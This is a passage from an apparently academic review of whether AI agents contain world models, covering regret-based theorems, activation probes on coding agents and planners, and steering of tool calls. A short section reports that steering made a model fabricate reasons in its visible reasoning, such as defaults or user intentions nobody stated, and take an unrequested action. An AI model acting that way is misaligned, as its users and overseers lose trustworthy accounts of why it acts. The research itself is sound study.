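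|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each press adds two sub-goals (pressing the button and getting the specified result), and the opening step adds one, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. For a perfect agent and P = 0.7, the bound is about 0.14. It falls to 0.05 with 100 presses and 0.014 with 1,000.

Greater competence also tightens the bound, but deeper goals can compensate for lower competence. An agent with δ = 0.9 on 100-press goals has the same bound as a perfect agent on 10-press goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

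The bound gives little information about rare outcomes. If a command destroys data once in 100 runs, the best bet over ten runs is that it never will, and the recovered probability is zero. That remains the best bet until the goal involves 69 runs. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem on shorter goals without having learned about rare but serious damage.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and measured the average error of the recovered probabilities. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and then hardly changed. For agents trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155, presumably because they had learned the environment poorly. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes δ equal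 to 1 and removes the guarantee, but the procedure still worked well when average regret was low.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to calculate which bet to take. The procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can recover a model from choices, but not whether an agent trained only to act would have a model to recover.

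### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals end at the next step. An agent that has two buttons and wants the light on immediately should press the one more likely to work. That is the left button whether the left and right buttons work with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of any single probability. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal however likely the outcome is.

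The agent's choice still shows that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one. That may be enough to guide an action. The coding agent in the date library needs to know which edit is more likely to break the local test, but not the exact probabilities. So an agent could be guided by expected results without having the kind of world model that the theorem concerns.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

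Language-model agents usually break two of the theorem's conditions, since they act partly at random and don't see the full state of the machine.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions. For a randomised agent, the observer notes which first step is more probable at each k and finds where the preference switches. With m presses, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but the guarantee is weaker than in the original theorem. For a perfect agent, ten presses and P = 0.7, the bound is about 0.32 instead of 0.14. The proof also requires δ below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would win at least half as often as the best agent while knowing nothing about the button.

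The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent only has to place the right bet at the first step. After that it can move at random, because it will eventually reach the button and press it ten times, whether or not it notices. This works because the goals refer to the real state of the environment and set no time limit. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and agents in practice have limited time. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities.

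*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that low regret alone doesn't reveal the underlying probabilities when part of the state is hidden, since different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour. The two results seem compatible, because Nayebi tests predictions about observations and Cifuentes uses goals about real states. A coding agent could face either kind of goal. A hidden test suite can check whether a file still exists, while an instruction to "finish without an error message" concerns only the output.

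Nayebi also replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with a more realistic one, low average regret. This adds an error term that greater depth doesn't remove. If average regret is 0.05, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.05, however many times the agent presses the button.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The observer can offer a choice between the button working several times in a row and failing several times in a row. With P = 0.7, three successes in a row (0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. From a perfect agent's choices in these two cases, the observer can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log m)/m.

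### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is one of the works that apply the theorem to language-model agents. Its introduction cites Richens and colleagues as having shown that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. That is a fair summary, but the theorem applies to a particular agent only if the agent's regret is low enough, which is hard to establish.

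Regret compares an agent with the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues could calculate the best success rate in an environment with 20 states, but nobody can do so for a typical website or code repository. Benchmark scores can't show whether an agent meets the proof's condition, because the proof needs low regret only on the betting goals, and ordinary web tasks don't include any. The web agent that Ding and colleagues trained failed most WebArena tasks, for example, but its regret on the betting goals is unknown.

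Another problem is that the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, even though foresight matters most for them.

A researcher could still try the procedure on a language model, for instance by including in a coding agent's goal a bet on whether an unreliable test will pass at most seven times in ten runs. But a capable model would probably estimate the test's reliability and work out the odds because the goal requires it. This would be another way of eliciting a prediction, with the same limits.

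Failing the procedure wouldn't prove that an agent lacks a predictive model, either. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might know its environment well but plan badly, in which case its choices wouldn't reveal what it knows.

### A model spread across many decisions

Even an agent that meets every condition may never form a prediction during a decision. For example, the agent could be a table that lists the best first step for each bet. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten values of k for each combination, the table needs 20,000 entries, which a computer can easily store. The entry for the button is "right" at k = 6 and "left" at k = 7, but the number 0.7 isn't stored anywhere in the table.

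An observer can recover the probability by comparing the two entries, but the agent never compares them, because in any one run it has one goal and reads one entry. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts such "glorified look-up tables" at the opposite end of a spectrum from agents that model their environment and adapt. The table still contains a world model by the theorem's definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous enough for any policy to count as implicitly containing one.

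Bickhard's objection to informational theories applies here, because only an outside observer has access to the probability. If the button broke, the agent would keep making the same bets, and the table would not record that an expectation had been wrong.

Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their main conclusion is that an agent can't become good at these goals without absorbing enough information to simulate the environment, so training an agent without an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one. This is also true of the table, since whoever filled it in needed that information.

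One reply to the objection is that no table could cover a realistic range of goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A neural network of limited size would have to reuse its computations, and it could do so efficiently by estimating the button's reliability once and applying that estimate to every bet. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the network's size and how training shapes it, and the theorem addresses neither. The proof also needs only a small set of goals, so a table of modest size can satisfy it.

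Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study what an agent must hold in memory during a run, which is closer to the level of a single decision. In their test, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. The up and down controls are swapped in half the runs, and the agent isn't told. Yamin and colleagues prove that when situations like these call for different actions at the same place, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of runs, compared with 19% for an agent without it. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and returned to the fork, a classifier could tell from its internal state whether the controls were swapped at least 97% of the time.

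The agent has this information when it chooses, and needs it to choose well. But the information may take the form of a rule, such as "press the opposite button", that doesn't predict where the agent will end up. Yamin and colleagues can recover transition probabilities from the agent's memory only by assuming that it also contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for a set of one-step test goals. Those values are expected results of the next step, so the assumption already contains most of the prediction.

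## Reading future outcomes from the model's activations

The classifier in the corridor test read whether the controls were swapped, which the agent had already found out. A researcher can train the same kind of classifier to predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a program's tests will pass ten steps from now. If it works on new tasks, the model may have encoded a prediction of that result. The researcher records the activations during an ordinary run, so no question prompts the model to do extra work. But the classifier can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the agent is about to do, and ruling these out takes several experimental controls.

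### How to train a probe for a future result

Suppose a researcher has a coding agent attempt many tasks and records its residual stream vector h at chosen tokens and layers. The researcher gives each vector a label y, which is 1 if the program passes its tests k steps later and 0 if it doesn't. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b but does not change the language model. The probe can only take a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it is unlikely to work out a test result by itself. A small neural network can extract more information from the same vector, but it may also compute more of the prediction itself.

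The choice of token determines what kind of prediction the probe can find. A vector from just before a tool call reflects only what the model had computed by then. A vector from the end of the call also reflects the call itself, and one from after the test log may only encode the result shown in the log.

The training and test data should contain different tasks. Ten runs on one task share the same bug report and files, so a probe trained on nine of them could predict the outcome of the tenth by identifying the task.

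A basic check is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels, which should lower its AUC to 0.5. This catches some mistakes in the procedure, but shuffling removes every real pattern, so it can't show whether the probe relies on an interesting one. A more demanding check compares the probe with a text-only predictor, which uses features that anyone could take from the transcript, such as the length of the bug report, the number of edits so far and the last test result. If this predictor does as well as the probe, the activations may contain nothing beyond a summary of the text. A persistence baseline, which here repeats the present label, shows how much of the probe's success comes from labels staying the same.

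### What probes find in coding agents

Silva and colleagues used this method on two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks were real software problems, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, giving 22,714 runs in total with a median length of 52 steps. The researchers recorded activations at five depths in the network for every fifth token the models wrote, and kept all runs of a task on the same side of the data split.

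After each edit, they saved the program and tested it for four properties. A program is well-formed if it parses or compiles, and fully correct if it passes the benchmark's test suite. The other two properties, regression and partial correctness, are defined above. Each label applies until the next edit, and the unedited program has labels too.

The table shows the AUC for the current program at the best layer.

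| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Fully correct | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Partially correct | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With shuffled labels, every probe scored between 0.50 and 0.51. Probes for full correctness scored only 0.59 to 0.66 on the first layer and did best on the middle layers, so they depend on processing deeper in the network. These probes still had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.78 when Silva and colleagues trained them on one benchmark and tested them on the other.

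The well-formedness scores on Pro are less impressive than they look. For Laguna, a probe on the first layer already scores 0.76, so it may be detecting something as simple as the programming language. These probes also scored close to chance on the other benchmark, Verified. Silva and colleagues attribute that to the benchmarks' different rates of syntax failure, since over 92% of the programs on Verified were well-formed.

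Even the scores for correctness could simply reflect whether the agent has edited the program yet. An unedited program can't, by definition, be partially correct or contain a regression, and it normally fails the benchmark's tests, since otherwise there would be nothing to fix, so nearly all positions before the first edit should have the same label. If half of all positions came before the first edit and 60% of the others followed a correct one, a predictor that checked only whether the agent had edited anything yet would have an AUC of 0.86, higher than any score in the table. These proportions are invented, but they show why a text-only predictor is needed for comparison, and Silva and colleagues don't report one.

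The agent may also have run some tests of its own since the last edit, in which case the probe could be reading a result already in the context. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the agent anticipates results.

The labels come from the benchmark's own test suite, which is hidden from the agent, so they also differ from the observations the agent receives. In the date library, the agent's test run might show two passes while a hidden test for leap years fails. An agent that expected two passes would have predicted its observation correctly, but the label for full correctness would be 0. A probe trained on these labels is trained to detect information about whether the program works, rather than about what the next log will show, though the user may care more about whether the program works.

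### Looking up to 50 steps ahead

To look for anticipation, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each number of steps ahead, from 0 to 50. They left out the last 50 steps of every run so that each probe used the same positions. The approximate AUCs for full correctness with Laguna were:

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

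The curves fall steeply for about 25 steps and then flatten. Silva and colleagues call this range the latent programming horizon and conclude that agents encode some information about their future programs long before writing them.

A persistence baseline could test that conclusion, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes one. It matters because labels last until the next edit and edits are rare, with a median of two per run. If m edits fall at random in a run of S steps, the chance that none falls within the next k steps is

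p = (1 − k/S)^m

With two edits in 52 steps, the chance that neither falls in the next ten steps is (42/52)², or about 0.65. In those cases the label ten steps ahead is the same as the present label, so a probe that read only the present program would appear to predict it.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the label stays the same with probability p and is otherwise redrawn at random with the same overall frequency. A probe that reads only the present label, with an AUC of A, then predicts the future label with an AUC of 0.5 + p(A − 0.5). The table applies this formula to Laguna at 25 steps.

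| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Median edits and steps per run | 2 in 55 | 4 in 56 |
| Chance of no edit within 25 steps | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| AUC expected from persistence alone | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| AUC reported | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Persistence alone could produce the whole result at 25 steps on Verified. The reported figure on Pro is much higher than persistence alone would produce, so something else must contribute if the estimate is roughly right.

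The estimate is crude. It uses medians for all runs, but the look-ahead probes used only runs of at least 50 steps, which may contain more edits. Edits also tend to cluster, and they often leave the label unchanged, such as when the agent tidies a program that already works. Those unchanged labels would make persistence stronger than the table suggests.

A better test would use only positions where the program currently fails, and have the probe predict whether it will pass k steps later. Every position would then have the same current label, so a persistence baseline couldn't score above 0.5. The probe could no longer benefit from persistence, though it might still benefit from detecting that a task is difficult.

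### Recognising a difficult task

Persistence can't explain why the curve stays above chance at 50 steps, because few runs go that long without an edit. The probe may instead be detecting how hard the task is. The experiment leaves out the last 50 steps of each run, so a 55-step run contributes only its first five, and the labels 50 steps ahead describe the program at the end of the run. For such a run, the probe is predicting from the agent's first few steps whether it will solve the task.

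Splitting by task doesn't prevent this. A probe can learn from the training tasks that vague bug reports or unfamiliar libraries usually lead to failure, and apply the same rule to new tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. The 20 runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. A predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would rank 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and tie on the 18 pairs that come from a single task. Counting each tie as half correct, its AUC would be 0.90 over all the runs but 0.5 within either task.

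In real benchmarks, an even larger share of the comparisons is between different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed the Verified runs from Silva and colleagues' dataset, where only 203 of the 500 tasks had both successful and failed runs by Laguna. About 0.07% of the comparisons behind the overall AUC were between runs of the same task, so the score depended almost entirely on distinguishing between tasks. They also cite earlier work in which a predictor reached 0.786 on Verified tasks from the problem statement alone, and 0.841 with other features of the task. Those figures come from a different set-up, but they suggest that a predictor could easily reach a plateau of 0.52 to 0.60 without any knowledge of the run.

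In comparisons between runs of the same task, every kind of predictor tested, including probes on hidden states, found only weak signals early in the run. The early monitors had within-task AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. These predictors were tested on whether the whole run would fail, so the results don't directly replace Silva and colleagues' curve at 10 or 25 steps, but at 50 steps the two questions are similar.

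A sense that the task is hard is information about the future, but it doesn't help the agent choose between edits because it is the same whichever one the agent makes. To find information that could help with that choice, researchers would need to compare different edits made from the same point in a run.

### Small programs with a persistence baseline

Jin and Rinard (2024) did compare their probes with a persistence baseline in an earlier study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on programs for a robot in an 8×8 grid. The robot can move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. Each training example showed five starting grids and the five grids the program should produce from them, followed by the program. The text never showed the states in between. After training,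 the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard used its activations to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. They predicted these features for the state after that command and after each of the next two. The persistence baseline is given the first of these states and predicts that the other two will be the same. The table shows accuracy in percent, combined over the three features.

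| Predictor | After the command being chosen | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Persistence baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the most powerful probe beats the baseline, and only when predicting two commands ahead, where it leads by 1.7 points. The linear probe scores 60.1% at that distance, which might have looked like good evidence of foresight without the baseline for comparison.

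The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, though, because the baseline is given the robot's current state, while the probes have to extract it from the activations. A predictor that assumed no change, but whose starting state was right only 82.3% of the time, would probably score well below 75.6% two commands later. The best probe's accuracy also falls by only 5 points over two commands, whereas the baseline's falls by 24. Jin and Rinard reasonably take this as a sign that the model encodes something about the commands it has yet to write. Some of the information may come from the prompt, however, which shows where the robot has to end up. Near the end of a program, a probe could use that final position to predict the state two commands later.

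### Checking what the probe itself has learned

Alternatively, the model may only record the starting grid and the commands, while the probe learns to execute them. Shuffled labels can't test this, because no rule can compute random states from the commands, so a probe that had learned to execute programs would also fail on shuffled labels.

Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands mean. Under their "flip" rules, for example, the command to turn right makes the robot turn left, and vice versa. They reran the model's programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the old ones. If the model had already worked out the states under the original rules, the new states should be harder to extract.

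The new states were harder to extract in every comparison. Two commands ahead, the linear probe's score fell from 60.1% to 54.3% under the flip rules, and the largest probe's score fell from 77.3% to 75.6%. The smaller drop suggests that the largest probe computes more of the prediction itself rather than reading it from the activations. That would weaken the evidence that the model anticipates outcomes, because only the largest probe beat the persistence baseline.

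A second set of rules, called "adversarial", reassigned all five commands and lowered the largest probe's score to 65.6%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the robot's state changes more often under these rules, which probably makes it harder for any probe to predict. The commands to pick up and put down a marker leave the robot's position and direction unchanged under the original rules, but make it turn under the adversarial ones. The flip rules don't have this problem, so their smaller effect is more trustworthy.

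The experiment also differs from an agent's situation because the model writes its whole program before anything runs and receives no observations from an environment along the way. The future states depend on the commands the model will choose, so a probe can predict those states only to the extent that it can predict the commands.

### Reading a result from the action's own tokens

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, used a design that can show whether a prediction differs between possible actions. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write complete plans for Blocksworld puzzles, in which a robot arm stacks blocks, and Logistics puzzles, in which aeroplanes deliver packages. The model learned from sequences of valid actions, without descriptions of the states in between, and nearly always solved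 new puzzles of the size it was trained on.

To build the probe data, Emami and colleagues cut each plan at a random step and appended each possible next action separately, including actions the rules forbid. They ran the model on each version and averaged its activations over the tokens of the appended action. Linear probes then predicted whether the action was valid and which statements about the puzzle would be true afterward.

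The probes predicted almost perfectly whether the arm would be empty, but the action's first word determines that. The arm holds a block after "pick-up" or "unstack" and is empty after "put-down" or "stack". A text-only predictor with four rules would match the probe on every valid action. Emami and colleagues didn't include one, and suggest that the score may be high because the two labels were about equally common. The probes did poorly at predicting which block would be on which, which depends on earlier moves as well as the latest action. Success there would have shown the model working out consequences. They also split the data at random, so the same partial plan could appear in both the training and test sets with different actions appended.

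Whether an action is valid depends on the current state as well as the action's wording, since the model can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. From the middle layers onward, the probes still separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. For an agent in a real environment, the equivalent would be encoding whether a command is about to produce an error.

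But the probes read the action's tokens, and the model produces the last of these only when it finishes writing the action. Information that appears there comes too late to guide the choice of that action. The model may have computed the same information earlier, while several actions were still possible, but to show this, probes would have to find it in activations from before the action begins. A coding agent could use the information in the action's tokens only if it considered a draft of the edit before making the tool call, or if outside software read the activations and stopped the call.

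The planners' output probabilities also differ from what probes find in their activations. Probes could tell valid from invalid actions in models trained on optimal plans, but the same models ranked all the valid actions above all the invalid ones in only 9% of Blocksworld tests and 4% of Logistics tests. These rankings don't prove that the models ignore validity when they choose, because a model trained on optimal plans gives nearly all its probability to one good action, and the order of the remaining actions may mean very little. Emami and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the information about validity when it plans.

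Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes on activations at the last token of tool calls from 18 models. For most of the models they analysed, the probes detected faulty calls with an AUC above 0.80, which could help stop a bad call before it runs. A probe trained on some types of error could often detect others, such as an invented parameter. However, an automatic checker produced the labels by examining the calls, and no tools were run. The probes therefore detect that a call is wrong, which doesn't require the model to anticipate what the tool would return.

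*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) and *Therefore I am. I Think* both probe activations before a tool call, but they decode whether the model is about to make the call, not what the result will be.

### When reward teaches an agent to track the state

A model needs some information about the current situation to predict what an action will do. Agent training usually rewards success rather than prediction, so it matters whether reward alone leads an agent to encode that information. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied this in small artificial tasks where the true state is always known.

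In one task, the agent sees a string of 0s and 1s and earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. It chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. To do well, it has to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Other tasks use different rules for moving between a small number of states. Because the rules are known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate and express each agent's success as a fraction of it.

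The controls are more thorough than in the studies of larger models. The probe's score is

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. An agent that spends 80% of its time in one state therefore gains nothing from a probe that always names that state. The training and test data come from different episodes. Allchin also trained the same kind of network directly on the true states, and it learned them perfectly, so a low score for an agent can't mean that its network was too small.

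Most of the agents were small recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters, which carry a memory vector from one symbol to the next. On the even-or-odd task, agents trained with a weak reinforcement learning method did no better than random play, and the probe found almost nothing. Agents trained with a stronger method reached about 80% of the best possible success rate, and the probe beat the majority guess by 13 to 20 percentage points. A network trained on the states beat the majority guess by about 46 points.

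Allchin then tested 153 randomly generated tasks and counted a task as a failure if average recovery was below 0.5. In 103 of them, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The even-or-odd task has this property, so every earlier 1 still affects the current state. Agents failed to encode the state in 86 of these 103 tasks and in 20 of the other 50.

Agents reached 85% of the best possible success rate in only 2 of the 106 tasks where the probe could not read the state, compared with 26 tasks where it could. In this set, then, agents that did well had nearly always learned to track the state. Tracking the state did not guarantee good results, though, since agents did poorly in 21 other tasks where the probe could read it.

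Allchin argues that learning is slow because a reward at the end gives little information about early choices. In the even-or-odd task, one random symbol after the agent's choice makes both outcomes equally likely. The choice affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every remaining symbol, at least until it has learned to react to the random ones. With ten symbols left and a 50% chance of controlling each, the probability of controlling them all is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. This explanation is plausible, though Allchin says it doesn't prove that learning is impossible.

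Adding a prediction task helped in some cases. In a counting task with five states, Allchin showed the agent an extra symbol at each step, which revealed the new state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. Without the prediction task, agents reached 90% of the best success rate, and the probe beat the majority guess by 38 points. When agents also had to predict each extra symbol before seeing it, these figures rose to 93% and 47 points, and the success rate on episodes longer than those used in training rose from 61% to 80%. Predicting the ordinary 0s and 1s gave no benefit in two simpler tasks, probably because the random digits among them carry no information about the state.

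Terminal output usually depends on the state of the machine, so predicting it is more like predicting the extra symbols. Pretraining may also give a language model some of this ability before reinforcement learning begins. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5 models, Allchin found that the state was already partly decodable in short tasks and remained so during training. In separate tests, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on counting tasks with three or more states, and recovery fell from 0.48–0.62 over 8 steps to 0.13–0.25 over 24. However, the Qwen agents could not write out their reasoning. An ordinary agent could write the count in its context and refer to it at every later step, instead of maintaining it in its activations.

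## Telling a predicted result from a planned action

A probe that decodes an agent's next tool call from its activations detects the agent's plan. An agent can plan to run a test suite without predicting whether the tests will pass.

A planned action is easy to mistake for a predicted result because some actions lead to certain results more often than others. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs tests at half its steps and opens files at the other half. Running tests produces an error 40% of the time, compared with 5% for opening a file. A probe that could read only the planned action would predict errors with an AUC of 0.75. It could do this even if the agent encoded nothing about failure, because the probe would learn from its labels that test runs fail more often.

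### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse lets researchers study planning separately from the prediction of results, because no environment responds to the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. They trained probes to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before that word appeared. In general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline using only token frequency. They did far better in couplets, and in all three model families the signal at the line break was clearest in the largest models.

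Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They used activation patching, replacing activations in one run with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme, though this figure is based on only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the same replacement had almost no effect. Their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line, even where a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may collect information from that word that later computation doesn't use.

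So a plan can be decodable in a place where the model doesn't use it. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the plan is for a word the model will write itself. A model that plans to end the line with "night" can carry out the plan by writing that word, but it can't control the contents of a test log this way.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

A tool call is also text the model writes, so the model can plan it in the same way. *Therefore I am. I Think* trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. It used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that need a tool with requests that don't. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped early in the reasoning and approached 1 by the end. The decision a probe predicted before the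 reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

As with Aghzal and colleagues' probe, this result doesn't prove that the models had already decided whether to call a tool. In the BFCL requests that don't call for a tool, the available tools don't fit the request, so a probe could predict the decision by detecting the poor fit.

The researchers also tried to change the decision by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. They computed the direction by taking the average activations before responses with a tool call and subtracting the average before responses without one. Adding this direction should encourage a call, and subtracting it should suppress one. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, measured on 100 new examples per figure.

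| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general. However, the steering continued while the model reasoned and wrote its response, so the results show that the direction influences tool calls, but not that its value before the reasoning determines the decision.

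Steering also changed the visible reasoning. Two judge models compared each steered response with the normal one. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen add a call. In 53 of these, the reasoning included made-up support for the call, such as a default value or an intention that the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning became hesitant and repetitive in 18 of the 27 cases where the judges agreed.

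In one example, the user asks Qwen to "play baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that the tool can't play music and declines. Under steering, it still describes the tool as a volume control, but then sets the volume to 100. This suggests that the direction represents a tendency to make calls, without representing any particular result. However, this is only one case, and written reasoning may not reflect what the model computes.

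### Choosing which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose between tools. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests. They could then guess which tool a new request needed by finding the average closest to its activations. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the activations pushed the model from one tool towards the other.

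With 15 invented tools, this steering made eight models write the name of the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible switches, compared with at most 1% without steering. An earlier conference abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gives a higher range, 77% to 100%, for 12 models. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Four of the tools' names begin with "get", so steering a weather request towards `get_news` at the last layer only makes the model more likely to write "get", and it then finishes the name as `get_weather`. When Wu and colleagues count only the first token of the name, the range for the eight models is 81% to 100%.

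Steering could work just by making the first token of a tool's name more likely. The earlier abstract attributes almost the whole effect to this, but the full paper finds it true only at the last layer. In three models, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that raises the probability of the tools' names. The rest of the direction still produced 92% to 100% of the switches at the most informative middle layers, but at most two switches at the last layer. The models therefore seem to make part of the choice before they convert it into a tool's name.

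The choice of tool can also be read from the model's activations in longer conversations. Wu and colleagues trained a probe on activations from just before the model wrote a tool's name, using recorded runs of an airline customer-service task. The probe picked the right tool from five to nine options 61% to 89% of the time. Always guessing the most common tool would have been right at most 57% of the time.

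These results are good evidence that models plan which tool to call, but a steered call can make little sense as a way to get a result. When the researchers steered the model towards a calculator for the request "Translate hello to French", it called the calculator with the expression `translate('hello', 'fr')`, which an ordinary calculator would reject.

According to the earlier abstract, the averages also "flag likely errors before they happen". An error here is a call that names a different tool from the one in the benchmark's answer key, regardless of what any tool returns, so flagging one doesn't require predicting a result. In two Gemma models, requests almost equally close to two tools led to 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls as requests much closer to one.

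The full paper reports AUCs of 0.61 to 0.78 for this warning sign in four models, based on only 13 to 61 errors per model. Wu and colleagues compared it with the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the full names of its two most likely tools. That difference directly measures how close the choice between the tools is, and it identified errors about as well as the warning sign did. The warning sign therefore most likely reflects uncertainty about which tool to choose.

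A forecast of the result would give different warnings from this measure. If an earlier message showed that the weather service was down, an agent might still be certain that the weather tool was the right one for the request, so this measure would give no warning of an error that a forecast would predict. The measure might also give a needless warning when either of two search tools would find the right page.

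### Judging that a tool is needed

A model might also judge whether it needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, first made six models answer questions without tools. The questions covered 15 kinds of task, which tested arithmetic, factual knowledge or the ability to carry out a procedure reliably. When a model got a question wrong, they labelled a tool as necessary for that model on that question. Probes on the last token of the prompt then predicted this label with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96.

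The label describes how well the model would do without the tool, but in the procedural tasks this is closely related to whether the model can predict the tool's output. For example, one task asks what a short Python program prints, and the tool runs the program. A model that answers correctly without the tool has predicted what the tool would return.

A model can detect that it needs a tool without predicting what the tool will return. One of the harder programs starts from 27, repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. It prints 111. A model could encode that the program runs for too long to trace, and predict nothing more specific than a number. The difference is even clearer in the factual tasks. One question is when the fictional "Accord of Velmorath" was signed, a date that exists only in the tool's database. The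 model can detect that it needs the tool just by recognizing that the name is unfamiliar.

On easy tasks, the model may already have worked out the answer. A capable model needs no tool to work out that `print(2+3)` prints 5 and `print(2+4)` prints 6. A probe that predicts whether the model needs a tool should give the same output for both programs, so its success doesn't show whether the activations encode the printed value. A researcher would have to train a probe on the printed value to test that.

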